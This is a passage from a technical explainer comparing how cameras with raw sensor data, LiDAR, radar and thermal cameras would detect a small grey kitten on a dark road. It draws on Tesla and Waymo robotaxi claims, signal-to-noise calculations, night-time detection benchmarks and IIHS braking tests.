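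Potter read the October reply as an aspiration, but by Musk's account Tesla was already using the method in April 2025. If so, the Austin cars presumably had it when Musk named kittens as the main problem, and it had not been enough. Tesla cannot gain again from bypassing the processor, but a larger network, such as the one in version 15, may still get more out of the raw readings.

The calculated figure of 4.1 already assumes that the software receives everything the sensor recorded. A camera whose processor discards information does worse, and raw input can at best bring it up to 4.1. Raw input doesn't remove read noise, which arises in the sensor before any processing. Even a sensor with no read noise would reach only 4.5, because most of the error in the example is shot noise, which is in the light itself.

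Even raising the ratio from 4.1 to 4.5 helps a little. If the software flags a patch only when its measured signal exceeds 5, the chance of flagging the kitten in a single frame rises from about 18 to 30 per cent. But the distance at which the ratio reaches 5 grows by only about a metre and a half, which a car at 45 mph covers in less than a tenth of a second.

Removing read noise helps more in very dim scenes. Suppose each pixel collects 2 electrons instead of 20, and the animal stands out more, with a contrast of 0.5. With a read noise of 2 the ratio is again 4.1, but with no read noise it is 7.1. At such low counts, the camera's own errors matter more than the randomness of the light, and careless rounding or smoothing by the processor would also matter more. So Musk's argument is strongest on almost unlit roads and weaker on a typical city street, where the problem is more often a lack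 of contrast.

KOCPC, a technology blog, argues that conventional processing discards far more than this. It compares the 256 brightness levels per colour in an ordinary 8-bit image with the 4,096 levels of the 12-bit sensor it says Tesla uses, and puts the difference at up to 16 times. This overestimates the loss in dark scenes, because gamma correction assigns many of the 256 levels to dark tones. With the standard curve for computer images, the steps closest to black are almost as fine as the 12-bit sensor's. The steps are much coarser in bright tones, so the full 12-bit readings should help more with glare than with darkness.

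Tesla has also chosen glare for its public demonstration. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes two images that Musk posted on 9 May. Sun glare washes out the road in one, while cars and lane markings are clear in the other, which Tesla's AI had processed. The images are good evidence that the method recovers detail from a bright scene, but little evidence of how it performs in a dark one, where the missing detail may never have reached the sensor.

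A related Tesla patent, US 11,215,999, describes a different method. GreyB's *Data Pipeline And Deep Learning System For Autonomous Driving*, a patent-analysis firm's summary of the patent, explains that an image signal processor splits each picture into components, such as edges and overall illumination. Each component enters the neural network at a different layer. Electrek quotes the patent as saying that each component can use the full resolution and bit depth of its data. The patent therefore shows Tesla trying to preserve what the sensor records while still using an image signal processor.

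Tesla has shown some of its data from poor visibility to the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, which is investigating how FSD performs in such conditions. In July 2025, Tesla gave the agency a presentation on direct photon counting. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the marked material secret, including "data points captured in low visibility situations", because competitors could benefit from it. Companies often make such requests, so the letter is not a sign that the results were bad, but it means outsiders don't have Tesla's measurements.

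### What Tesla tells its drivers

Tesla's written instructions are more cautious than Musk's remark. *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the Model Y manual, warns that the features "may not work as intended" in poor visibility, such as on "poorly lit roadways at night". Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* goes further, stating that low visibility, including low light, "can significantly degrade performance".

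The first page also warns that direct sunlight or oncoming headlights can interfere with the cameras' view, and the second lists direct sun alongside rain and fog. These warnings seem inconsistent with Musk's answer to Langan. Tesla may have kept them to cover older cars and software, or out of legal caution. But if Tesla were confident that raw readings had solved glare and darkness, it would have little reason to describe the loss of performance as significant.

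Other warnings on the Tesla page are more relevant to the kitten. One is that "pavement seams or other high-contrast lines" can interfere with how Autosteer, an older lane-keeping feature, detects lane markings. Detecting animals is a different task, but the warning shows that road seams have caused problems before. Another warning is that Summon, which moves the car short distances with no driver inside, cannot detect obstacles lower than the bumper. None of these warnings describes the driverless software in Austin or gives an error rate.

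### What researchers have found with raw images

Academic tests give a better idea of how much raw data helps. Researchers usually score a detector by its mean average precision, a figure from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. Scores from different sets of images are not comparable because some sets are much harder.

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result for Musk in *Dark-ISP*. They trained detectors on 1,800 dark photographs and tested them on another 430. With conventional processing, the larger of their two detectors scored 59.1 on compressed images of low bit depth and 67.3 on full-depth sensor data. When the researchers let the processing adapt to each image and trained it together with the detector, the score rose to 70.4.

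However, their results do not support removing the processing altogether. The same detector scored 65.1 on full-depth data with only the most basic conversion to colour, about two points lower than with conventional processing. On night photographs from a Sony camera, the same change cut the score from 28.3 to 19.7. On a larger set of artificially darkened images, full-depth data with conventional processing scored 21.5, compared with 21.4 for the compressed version. The benefit in the first test came from keeping the full depth of the data, but the detector still needed the dark tones brightened to make good use of them.

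Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a set of 7,785 raw images that includes rain, fog and low light. On the low-light images, raw data raised one detector's score only from 16.1 to 16.7, but another's from 15.2 to 18.5. They then replaced each detector's first layer with one that is designed for raw data and treats bright and dark areas differently. The low-light scores rose to 20.9 and 20.1.

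Those figures roughly match or exceed the 21.0 and 18.3 that the same detectors scored with ordinary pictures in normal light. Better use of the sensor's data can therefore make up for much of what a conventional system loses in the dark. But the redesigned networks also improved in normal light, to 26.7 and 25.4, so they still scored between five and six points lower in the dark.

Processing raw data need not add much delay. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) presents a small processing network that handles a 3840 × 2160 image in under 27 milliseconds, in which time a car at 45 mph travels about half a metre. Using raw data can also save power. *RAWild* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which skipping most processing stages preserved accuracy while the sensor used less power. Tesla may therefore have good reasons to bypass the processor even where doing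 so doesn't improve the car's vision.

These experiments differ considerably from the case of a kitten in Austin. In their first test, Guo and colleagues used dark photographs from a professional Canon camera, whose pixels are much larger than a typical car camera's and collect more light. The photographs show objects such as cars, chairs and bottles, but no animals. Most of the tests also use single photographs, although *RAWild* notes that researchers have begun tracking objects in dark raw video, which is closer to what a car does.

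### What else gives the animal away

The calculation treats the kitten as a uniform patch in a single frame, which makes the camera's task harder than it usually is. Combining four frames doubles the signal-to-noise ratio, from 4.1 to 8.2 in the example, a far larger gain than removing all the read noise would give. Capturing four frames at 30 frames a second takes 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels less than 3 metres. The software has to align the frames as the kitten grows in the image. Combining them does not help if the contrast is zero or if the network classifies the kitten as tar in every frame.

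Movement also helps. As the car advances, the texture of the road moves through the image in a predictable pattern, and a running animal breaks that pattern. Even a kitten sitting still has height, so it hides a changing strip of road behind it as the car gets closer, which a flat tar seam doesn't do. Over several frames, the software can use this difference to tell the two apart if it can make out the edges.

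Cats' eyes have a reflective layer behind the retina that sends light back towards its source. The camera is close enough to the headlights to catch some of it, so the eyes can appear far brighter than anything around them, even if each fills less than one pixel. The camera catches this reflection only when the cat faces the car.

The animal's shadow can be easier to see than the animal. Headlights sit lower than the camera, so the camera sees part of the shadow over the animal's back. With headlights 65 centimetres above the road and a camera at 1.4 metres, the same kitten 40 metres away casts a shadow 12 metres long, and the camera can see roughly the last 7 metres. In the image, this strip is about as tall as the kitten. Each headlight casts its own shadow and partly lights the other's, so the contrast could approach 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the fur. Street lamps weaken the shadow, and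 the software must still learn that such a dark strip can mean an animal.

### Would a human driver see it?

People also struggle to see a grey kitten on a dark road, partly because shot noise limits the eye as it does a camera. A young adult's pupil can open to about 7 millimetres in the dark, which lets in more light than a typical car camera's lens, and the eye adds up light over roughly a tenth of a second. But the retina responds to only a small share of the photons that enter the eye, while a good silicon sensor records most of those that reach it.

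The eye also works poorly on a lit street at night. Its most sensitive cells, the rods, need about half an hour of darkness to adapt fully, and headlights and street lamps keep interrupting that adaptation. Rods cannot distinguish colours, and the centre of the retina, where people see the finest detail, has no rods. A driver may therefore notice something at the edge of vision and lose it when looking straight at it. Older drivers have smaller pupils and more trouble with glare. But people know from a lifetime of experience what a cat looks like and how it might behave, and they can often recognise one from a poor glimpse.

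A computer's clearest advantage is its reaction time. Drivers typically need around 1.5 seconds to respond to something unexpected. Including that delay, they need about 33 metres to stop from 30 mph and 59 metres from 45 mph, and the longer distance is close to the limit of many low beams. If a human-driven car and an automated car have the same brakes, and each detects the kitten 36 metres ahead while travelling at 45 mph, the human-driven car reaches it at about 40 mph and the automated one at about 13 mph. This assumes that the automated car responds in half a second and that its software recognises the kitten as early as the driver does.

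## Would LiDAR or radar detect the kitten?

Lambert calls spotting an animal in low light and low contrast "the exact thing lidar and radar handle". He is mostly right about LiDAR at the distances that matter on a slow city street, though few laser pulses hit an animal as small as a kitten. His claim is weaker for radar. Thermal cameras, which detect body heat, are a third option that at least one robotaxi company uses.

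### How LiDAR finds an object on the road

LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. A one-nanosecond error would shift a point by 15 centimetres, the height of the kitten, so the timing must be accurate to about a tenth of a nanosecond.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes a large set of recordings that Waymo released to researchers. The five LiDAR units on each car produced about 177,000 points per sweep, ten times a second. Most points in a street scene fall on the road, buildings and other large objects, so the software has to find the few that matter.

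One common method starts by separating objects from the ground. The points where pulses hit a flat road form smooth curves around the car, and an object breaks a curve by reflecting pulses before they reach the road. If the LiDAR unit is 2 metres above the road and the kitten is 30 metres away, a pulse that hits the kitten halfway up would otherwise have travelled another 1.2 metres to the asphalt. *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) looks for these breaks and treats a run of points between two of them as a possible object.

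The software then groups neighbouring points into objects and classifies each one by its size, shape and movement. Many neural networks do all of this at once. They divide the space around the car into a grid and learn which patterns of points belong to a car, a cyclist or a traffic cone.

### Does grey fur reflect the laser?

LiDAR works slightly better in the dark, because sunlight adds noise to the detector. Contrast with the road hardly matters, because even a kitten the same grey as the asphalt reflects the pulse back sooner than the road behind it would.

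LiDAR can detect the kitten only if its fur reflects some of the pulse. Car LiDAR units commonly use near-infrared light with a wavelength of 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and fur tends to reflect more of this than of visible light. The pelts of caribou, musk oxen, seals and polar bears reflect 40 to 60 per cent of the light at their peak, between 1,100 and 1,400 nanometres, and more than 20 per cent at 1,800. Pigment is part of the reason fur reflects more near-infrared than visible light. According to *Infrared antenna-like structures in mammalian fur*, eumelanin, a dark pigment common in mammals' hair, absorbs visible light strongly but becomes transparent at longer wavelengths.

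Coat colour still makes some difference. *Color and Near‐Infrared Reflectance Covary in Distinct Ways Across Taxa* reports that animals that reflect more visible light also tend to reflect more near-infrared light, and that near-infrared reflectance rises more steeply with visible reflectance in mammals than in lizards and snakes. A dark cat therefore probably returns a weaker LiDAR signal than a pale one.

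Dark fur matters little at short range. When an object is wider than the laser beam, its echo weakens with the square of the distance. If a LiDAR unit can just detect a surface that reflects 10 per cent of the light at 200 metres, it can detect one that reflects about 0.2 per cent at 30 metres, and fur reflects more than that. So Tangermann's claim that LiDAR could pick up kittens of any shade is reasonable as far as shade goes, but the kitten's size is a bigger problem.

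### How many pulses hit the kitten?

At 30 metres, a kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 centimetres high spans about 0.38° by 0.29°. If LiDAR pulses are 0.1° apart in both directions, nearly four fit across the kitten and nearly three from bottom to top, which makes about 11 points. At 60 metres, the kitten spans half the angle in each direction, so it gets a quarter as many points, or about 3.

Waymo's older sensors had wider spacing than this. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), a paper on generating artificial LiDAR scans, reports that the roof sensor in Waymo's public recordings captures 64 rows of 2,650 measurements. Sun and colleagues report that the sensor has a 20° vertical view, which puts the rows about 0.31° apart on average. The measurements within each row are about 0.14° apart.

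| Distance to the kitten | Points per sweep at 0.1° spacing | Points per sweep from Waymo's older roof unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 98 | 23 |
| 20 m | 25 | 5.8 |
| 30 m | 11 | 2.6 |
| 40 m | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 60 m | 2.7 | 0.6 |

These are averages, and a single sweep can miss the kitten. At 30 metres, the older unit's rows are 16 centimetres apart, slightly more than the kitten's height, so occasionally one row passes above it and the next below. A car travelling at 30 mph is 1.3 metres closer by the next sweep. Each row then crosses the kitten's position about 9 centimetres higher, so two consecutive misses are unlikely at that distance.

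Larger objects show the same pattern. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) tested roadside LiDAR units and found that a bicycle at about 20 metres returned roughly as many points as a car at about 40 metres. At the same distance, a bicycle therefore returns about a quarter as many points as a car, and a kitten would return far fewer than either.

Waymo's own claims are about people, and Waymo (2021) says its LiDAR lets the car spot a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night. A person 1.7 metres tall and 45 centimetres wide covers about 25 times the area of the kitten, so a kitten at 20 metres returns about as many LiDAR points as a person at 100 metres. If a block is about 100 metres long, Waymo's claim suggests that its LiDAR could detect a kitten at about 20 metres, just enough distance for a car to stop from 30 mph.

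The newest sensors should do better. Waymo (2026) says the LiDAR in its sixth-generation equipment works at greater distances and "with better fidelity", but it doesn't give the spacing between LiDAR points. The same equipment includes 17-megapixel cameras, which Waymo describes as a generation ahead of other car cameras in low light. If one of these cars brakes for a kitten at night, the camera may have contributed as much as the LiDAR to detecting it.

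In the earlier camera example, the kitten covered about 100 pixels at 40 metres, compared with six LiDAR points at 0.1° spacing and one or two from the older roof unit. But each pixel differed from the road by less than the random noise, while a single LiDAR point can be more than a metre nearer than the road behind it. If the kitten's contrast with the road falls to zero, the number of LiDAR points stays the same, but the camera has only the animal's shadow, eyes or movement to detect.

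### What can software do with so few points?

Sun and colleagues class a labelled object as difficult if it has five or fewer LiDAR points. The kitten would meet that definition beyond about 21 metres with Waymo's older roof unit and beyond about 44 metres with 0.1° spacing. For pedestrians not classed as difficult, their basic LiDAR detector had an average precision of 71.3 out of 100 within 30 metres and 47.0 beyond 50 metres.

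That detector would have struggled to detect a kitten. It divided the ground into squares 33 centimetres wide, so a whole kitten could fit in one square, and its training data had no labels for animals. Waymo's cars presumably use a much better detector than this 2019 research baseline.

Software can also combine the points from several sweeps. *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (2023) combines five and calls this step essential at long range. A car travelling at 45 mph needs 39 metres to stop. If the last of the five sweeps comes at that distance from the kitten, the older roof unit will have collected about six points on it in total. The car travels 8 metres in the 0.4 seconds between the first sweep and the last, and the software has to correct for this. The points then line up if the kitten is sitting still, but they spread over more than a metre if it is running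 at 3 metres per second.

Recognising the object is harder than finding it. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) tested detectors on recordings from a 32-row LiDAR unit. A LiDAR-only detector scored 75.7 for traffic cones within 30 metres but 6.6 for debris. Cones are also small, but they are common and similar in shape. The detector scored 4.3 for pushchairs, which the paper notes even people struggle to find in LiDAR data.

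Adding a camera detector raised the score for pushchairs to 42.0 and the average across all rare types of object from 4.3 to 29.2. When the researchers replaced the camera detector's output with correct labels, the average reached 73.6. The LiDAR had therefore located most of the rare objects well enough, and the main weakness was in identifying them.

Darkness affects the camera more than the other sensors, so LiDAR may show that something small is on the road while the camera image is too poor to identify it. Combining the two also brings a risk when they disagree. The method in this test discards any camera detection that the LiDAR doesn't match, so it would miss a kitten that only the camera had found.

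More training examples help. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings from six cities, including Austin, with labels for 30 types of object, including dogs. On these recordings, the same LiDAR detector scored 30.2 for rare types, compared with 3.5 on the other set before the researchers improved its training. They think the larger number of examples is the likely reason. Tesla can also collect more examples of animals for its cameras, so this advantage is not unique to LiDAR.

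A car doesn't always have to identify an object before braking for it. Miller argues in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that LiDAR and radar detect physical objects whatever they look like and however rarely the system has encountered them. This is an advantage over a camera system that has to recognise the kitten before it reacts. But a plastic bag or a clump of leaves can produce the same handful of points as a kitten, and a car can't brake hard for all of them.

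Some clues can help distinguish a bag from a kitten. A bag may drift with the wind, and thin plastic can let part of the pulse through, producing a second echo from the road behind it. The car can also slow down gently while it collects more data. As it approaches from 30 to 10 metres, the older roof unit goes from recording about 3 points per sweep to 23, enough for a rough outline.

### Where LiDAR can miss a kitten

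A kitten is low enough to merge with the road in the LiDAR data. The software has to estimate where the road surface is, and at 30 metres an error of 0.2° in the slope shifts the estimate by 10 centimetres, two thirds of the kitten's height. Roads also have bumps and slope towards the gutter. If the software ignores everything less than 20 centimetres above the estimated surface, it discards the kitten. A lower threshold keeps the kitten but produces more false alarms, and a cat lying down is even harder to distinguish from the road.

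A roof-mounted LiDAR can miss a kitten close to the car because the roof blocks its view or its pulses pass over the kitten. The lowest pulses from Waymo's older roof unit point 17.6° below the horizontal, so from a height of 2 metres they reach the road about 6 metres away. Waymo covers this gap with short-range LiDAR units around the sides of the car, which Waymo (2020) introduced partly to deal with blind spots. In the public recordings, these units have 200 rows and a view that extends straight down. The rows are about 5 centimetres apart at 5 metres, so roughly three would cross a kitten at that distance.

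None of the sensors Waymo describes covers the space under the car. If a cat crawls underneath while the car is waiting, the software has to keep track of the fact that it went in and has not come out. This is a practical danger for taxis, which often stop beside the kerb. KitKat, a San Francisco cat, was sitting under a stopped Waymo before the car killed it in 2025.

Parked cars block laser pulses just as they block a camera's view. A kitten that runs out at 3 metres per second from a gap 1.5 metres to the side will be in front of the car half a second later. If the car takes half a second to respond, its brakes will only just be starting to act by then, whichever sensors it uses.

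LiDAR does have an advantage if the cat is under a parked car, because its laser lights a space that street lamps barely reach. Suppose the parked car is 10 metres to the side and has 18 centimetres of clearance. A unit 60 centimetres above the road can send pulses right across the ground underneath, while one on the roof reaches only the first metre. If the low unit detects the cat, the robotaxi can slow down before the cat runs out.

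Water droplets in rain and fog scatter LiDAR's light and return their own echoes. Waymo's older units recorded two echoes per pulse, so they could still detect an object behind a raindrop. They also measured how far each echo was stretched in time. Sun and colleagues found that a weak, very stretched echo was a strong sign of dust, fog or rain, which helps the software reject false objects.

Fog weakens the pulse in both directions. If visibility is 100 metres, about a sixth of the light survives the round trip to a kitten 30 metres away. If visibility is 50 metres, less than 3 per cent survives. The LiDAR unit in the earlier example, which can detect a surface that reflects 10 per cent of light at 200 metres in clear air, would receive much more light than it needs at 100 metres' visibility, but barely enough at 50. Miller describes a Waymo that pulled over safely in dense fog in San Francisco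 and suspended the trip. Waymo says its sixth-generation LiDAR works better in bad weather and heavy road spray, but gives no figures.

### Would radar help?

Rain and fog affect radar much less than they affect LiDAR. Modern car radars commonly work at about 77 GHz, where the waves are about 4 millimetres long. Microcontroller Tips gives the standard equation for the strength of the echo:

Pr/Pt = σ·Gr·Gt·λ² / ((4π)³·R⁴)

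Here Pr is the power the radar receives and Pt is the power it transmits. Gr and Gt describe how well the antennas focus the waves, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. The radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly the object returns the waves. It is an area, but it also depends on the object's shape and material.

A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the waves spread out both on the way to the kitten and on the way back. At twice the distance, the echo is 16 times weaker. A LiDAR beam is narrow enough that most of each pulse can still land on the kitten at 30 metres, so its echo weakens only with the square of distance.

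The European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured the radar cross-sections of people and pedestrian dummies at 24 and 77 GHz in 2012, but no one appears to have published a measurement of a cat at 77 GHz. *Photonic Radar for Contactless Vital Sign Detection* (2022) uses 1 square metre for a person at about 30 GHz. If the cross-section shrinks in proportion to the visible area, a kitten's would be about 0.04 square metres.

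Because the echo depends so steeply on distance, a 25-fold smaller cross-section reduces the detection range by a factor of only about 2.2. A radar that can detect a person at 100 metres would receive an equally strong echo from the kitten at about 45 metres. Even if the true cross-section is ten times smaller than this estimate, the distance is still about 25 metres. The vital-signs study also tested whether radar could measure the breathing of a cane toad 13 centimetres long, but it used only one toad, in a laboratory, with the beam focused on it.

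On a street, the radar has to separate the kitten's echo from all the others. Even if an imaging radar can distinguish directions 1° apart, each direction covers a strip about half a metre wide at 30 metres. That strip may contain part of a kerb, a drain cover or a drinks can as well as the kitten, and metal objects can return much stronger echoes than an animal.

Radar can often pick out an object by its speed, but this works badly for a kitten sitting still, because the kitten and the road approach the car at the same speed. It also works less well for a kitten running straight across the car's path, because radar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. Older car radars often filtered out echoes from stationary objects, partly so that the car wouldn't brake for bridges and manhole covers.

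Waymo says its imaging radar is better than traditional car radars at detecting objects that are stopped or barely moving. But its long-range example is a motorcyclist hundreds of metres away, and it publishes no results for small animals. Radar might well detect a cat running towards the car, and it could add some evidence about one sitting in the road, but Lambert's word "handle" is too strong. Tesla removed an older, coarser kind of radar in 2021, and keeping it would probably not have solved the problem of the grey kitten.

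### Would a thermal camera do better?

A thermal camera is a passive sensor, but it doesn't need visible light because it records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. If the surface of a kitten's fur is 30 °C and the road is 20 °C, the kitten emits about 14 per cent more radiation than the same area of road. That is only slightly more than the 10 per cent contrast in the earlier camera example, but a good thermal camera can distinguish differences of about 0.05 °C, so the 10 °C difference is roughly 200 times the noise.

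Heat also helps with recognition. A bag or a tar seam is usually about as warm as its surroundings, so a warm patch of the right size is probably an animal. LiDAR lacks this information, and an ordinary camera may not provide it in the dark.

Hot weather in Austin could reduce the advantage of thermal imaging. Asphalt stores heat, so after a hot day the road may be about as warm as the kitten's fur for part of the evening. The kitten would then be hard to distinguish from the road in a thermal image, as it is in an ordinary one, until the road cooled.

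Amazon's Zoox uses thermal cameras alongside other sensors. 4brad's *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras* reports that each vehicle has four 640 × 480-pixel thermal cameras at its corners. FLIR, the supplier, says they help the vehicle identify pedestrians, cyclists and animals by day and night. Waymo doesn't list thermal cameras among its sixth-generation sensors, and Tesla's robotaxis have none.

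If Zoox's four cameras cover the full circle, each has to cover at least 90°, which leaves about seven pixels per degree. A kitten would then take up five or six pixels at 30 metres and about 22 at 15 metres. That may be enough to show that a warm animal is on the road, though perhaps not to tell a kitten from a small dog, a difference that hardly matters for braking.

According to SPIE's *Autonomous vehicle industry remains cool to thermal imaging*, Cadillac offered drivers a thermal display about five years before BMW did, and BMW's began highlighting people and animals automatically in 2008. But neither FLIR nor SPIE gives a detection rate for animals as small as a kitten, and Zoox does not appear to have published one.

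## How do camera and LiDAR systems compare when tested at night?

In published night tests, detectors that use LiDAR score higher than detectors that use only cameras, although cameras have narrowed the gap since 2022. Cameras do better in tests of whole cars, where some cars without LiDAR, including Teslas, usually brake in time for an adult-sized dummy in the dark. None of these tests used a target as small as a cat.

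### How researchers score detectors

Many researchers test their detectors on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 street recordings that each last about 20 seconds. The recording cars carried six cameras and a LiDAR unit with 32 rows. The detection score covers ten kinds of object (cars, trucks, buses, trailers, construction vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians, barriers and traffic cones), but not animals.

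The main score is again mean average precision, from 0 to 100. According to *CoreNet* (2025), a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the labelled object's centre. Researchers calculate the score with distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then average over the four limits and the ten classes.

This method favours LiDAR in two ways. LiDAR measures distance directly, while a camera detector has to estimate it, and one that places a pedestrian 1.5 metres too far away fails at two of the four limits. The scoring also leaves out any labelled object that returned no LiDAR or radar points, so a LiDAR detector is not penalised for missing it.

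The night sample is small. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) counts 5,282 labelled moments by day and 587 at night in the nuScenes validation set. At two labelled moments per second, the night portion is about five minutes of driving. *UP-Fuse* (2026) reports that the night scenes contain no buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones. The standard scoring software gives a class with no examples a zero, so even a perfect detector could score only 60 at night.

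### How far have cameras caught up?

*BEVFusion* (2022) compared a LiDAR-only detector with a camera-only one by day and at night. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) repeated the comparison with two newer camera-only detectors.

| Detector | Sensor | Day | Night | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 62.8 | 35.4 | *BEVFusion* |
| BEVDet variant | Cameras | 33.7 | 13.5 | *BEVFusion* |
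| Sparse4Dv3 | Cameras | 48.7 | 31.9 | *Bridging Perspectives* |
| DualViewDistill | Cameras | 51.5 | 30.6 | *Bridging Perspectives* |

The score of CenterPoint, the LiDAR detector, fell by almost half at night, although LiDAR doesn't need light. The missing classes probably explain most of that fall. If four of the ten classes scored zero, CenterPoint averaged 59 on the other six, not far below its daytime score. Comparing detectors on the same night scenes is therefore more reliable than comparing night scores with daytime scores.

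In 2022 the camera detector scored 22 points lower than the LiDAR detector at night. Newer camera detectors come within 5 points of that LiDAR score. Part of the improvement comes from using information from earlier frames, which both newer detectors do. But the two papers may have divided the scenes differently. Their figures put cameras closer to LiDAR at night than by day, which would be odd if the scenes were the same.

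LiDAR and fused detectors have improved too. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) reports a score of 72.5 on the nuScenes test set for a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, and lists 65.5 for the best LiDAR-only detector. The best camera-only detector it lists scores 42.2, but that detector is old. *Bridging Perspectives* lists a camera-only detector at 63.5, only 2 points behind LiDAR alone, compared with a difference of almost 20 points in 2022. These scores are weak evidence about performance at night because they combine day and night driving, and most of nuScenes is daytime driving.

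Cameras beat LiDAR by day in one of *BEVFusion*'s tests, which measured how well software could map road features such as crossings, lane dividers and pavements. Cameras scored 57.4 and LiDAR 48.9, because painted markings are easier to see than to detect by measuring distance. At night, cameras fell to 30.8 and LiDAR to 37.0, and combining the two raised the camera score by 12.8 points.

Combining cameras and LiDAR doesn't always help, however. *UP-Fuse* reports an experiment that trained models on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 night scenes. Three models that used both sensors scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their LiDAR-only versions because they had learned to rely on the camera in daylight and still did so in the dark. A fourth model, which estimated how reliable each part of the image was, avoided the loss. Zhao and colleagues address the same problem with software that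 chooses cameras, LiDAR or both for each possible object.

Some of what cameras lose at night is therefore due to training and software. *DarkDriving* (2026) improved detection by brightening the front camera's night images before passing them to detectors trained only on daytime scenes. *VLMFusionOcc3D* (2026) changed only the software of a model that uses both cameras and LiDAR, and raised its night score from 11.8 to 17.3. That score measures how well the model identifies what fills each part of the space around the car, so it is not comparable with the scores in the table.

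### What newer night recordings add

Two sets of recordings from late 2026 contain a larger share of night driving than nuScenes does. For *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) drove 19.3 kilometres by day and 12.7 at night through roadworks on a German motorway, with six cameras and a 128-row LiDAR unit. They trained and tested three detectors separately for day and night. The camera-only detector scored 37 by day and 33 at night, the LiDAR-only detector 76 and 78, and the detector that combined both 75 and 78.

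LiDAR thus led by 39 points by day and 45 at night, and most of that lead had nothing to do with darkness. The camera detector's average position error was 0.87 metres in both conditions, compared with about 0.2 metres or less for LiDAR. An error of that size lowers the score considerably but would matter less for deciding whether to brake. The camera detector, PETR, is also a 2022 design that scores well below newer ones on nuScenes.

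Xie and colleagues warn against comparing their day and night scores directly, because they left buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of the night test for lack of examples. The night recordings contain only two pedestrians. The night scores therefore mostly cover cars, lorries and barriers, which are large and often carry lights or reflectors.

*TriLICT* (Zhang, Sier and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software could recognize pedestrians in the dark, using a small wheeled robot with a camera and a 128-row LiDAR unit. The software had to mark which parts of each image showed cars or people. The researchers scored it by dividing the overlap between the marked and correct areas by the total area the two covered together.

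By day, the camera-only version of their model scored 80.6 per cent and the fused version 80.4. At night, the camera-only version fell to 52.6 and the fused version to 74.0. The best camera-only model they tried scored 56.2 at night. For people alone, the best camera-only score at night was 49.0, compared with 74.3 for the fused version, even though the people were much closer to the robot at night and looked far larger in the images.

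This is the strongest of these results in favour of LiDAR, but the conditions were extreme. Most of each night image was almost black, so the researchers couldn't label objects from it reliably. They labelled the LiDAR data instead, using a short-wave infrared camera and a second LiDAR unit to help. The labels therefore came partly from the sensor under test, and any small error in aligning the LiDAR data with the camera image would count against the camera. A camera captures much more detail on a road lit by headlights and street lamps.

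### Small objects and animals

The traffic cone is the nuScenes class closest in size to a kitten, but the night scenes contain no cones, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about small objects in the dark. In the *WorkIng* recordings, a pedestrian returned an average of 51 LiDAR points by day. A kitten has about a twenty-fifth of a person's visible area, so it would have returned about two points at the same distances.

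*BEVFusion* found that adding cameras to LiDAR helped most with small and distant objects, because few laser pulses hit them. That result combines all lighting conditions. Cameras contribute less at night, so the benefit for small objects is probably smaller then.

*Bridging Perspectives* reports that a camera-only detector scored lower at longer range on Argoverse 2, the set of recordings that labels dogs. The detector averaged 40.6 across 26 kinds of object within 50 metres, but 26.4 when the range extended to 150 metres. These results don't separate day from night.

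Researchers who study animals on dark roads often use thermal cameras. For *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025), researchers drove slowly through a neighbourhood in the North Carolina mountains around dawn and dusk in April. In four days they collected about 40,000 thermal images in clear weather, heavy rain and dense fog. The air was between 7 and 18 °C, and a deer is many times the size of a small cat, so the images are weak evidence of how well a thermal camera would detect a cat on warm asphalt in Austin.

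Collecting such images takes time, so *Synthetic Thermal Image Generation for Real-Time Animal Detection Under Low-Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes detectors trained on imitation thermal images, made by converting 514 ordinary animal photographs. These images can teach a detector what a warm animal might look like, but ordinary photographs don't measure heat, so the software has to infer which parts would appear warm. Neither animal study compares its method with LiDAR.

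### Do cars without LiDAR brake in time at night?

Researchers calculate detection scores from every labelled object around the car at every labelled moment, including objects the car will never hit, so the scores don't measure collision rates. To avoid hitting a kitten, a car needs to detect only the kitten in its path, but early enough to stop.

The public detectors also differ from the software in a Tesla or a Waymo. *BEVFusion* and *Bridging Perspectives* ran their day and night tests on images shrunk to 704 × 256 pixels. If each image covers about 70° horizontally, a kitten 40 metres away would fill about 6 pixels, compared with 100 in the earlier camera example.

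Track tests measure whether a car hits the target. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American non-profit funded by insurers, which save money when any make of car crashes less and so have little reason to favour one manufacturer. In August 2022, it introduced a night test of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, a system that brakes if the driver fails to react. Four of the first 23 models earned the top rating, and more than half earned only a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

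The results have since improved. IIHS's *2026 Tesla Model Y* gives the car, which Tesla also uses as a Robotaxi, the top rating, "good", for avoiding pedestrians. But Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs* notes that IIHS uses its child-sized dummy only in daylight, so the rating doesn't show how the car responds to a smaller target in the dark.

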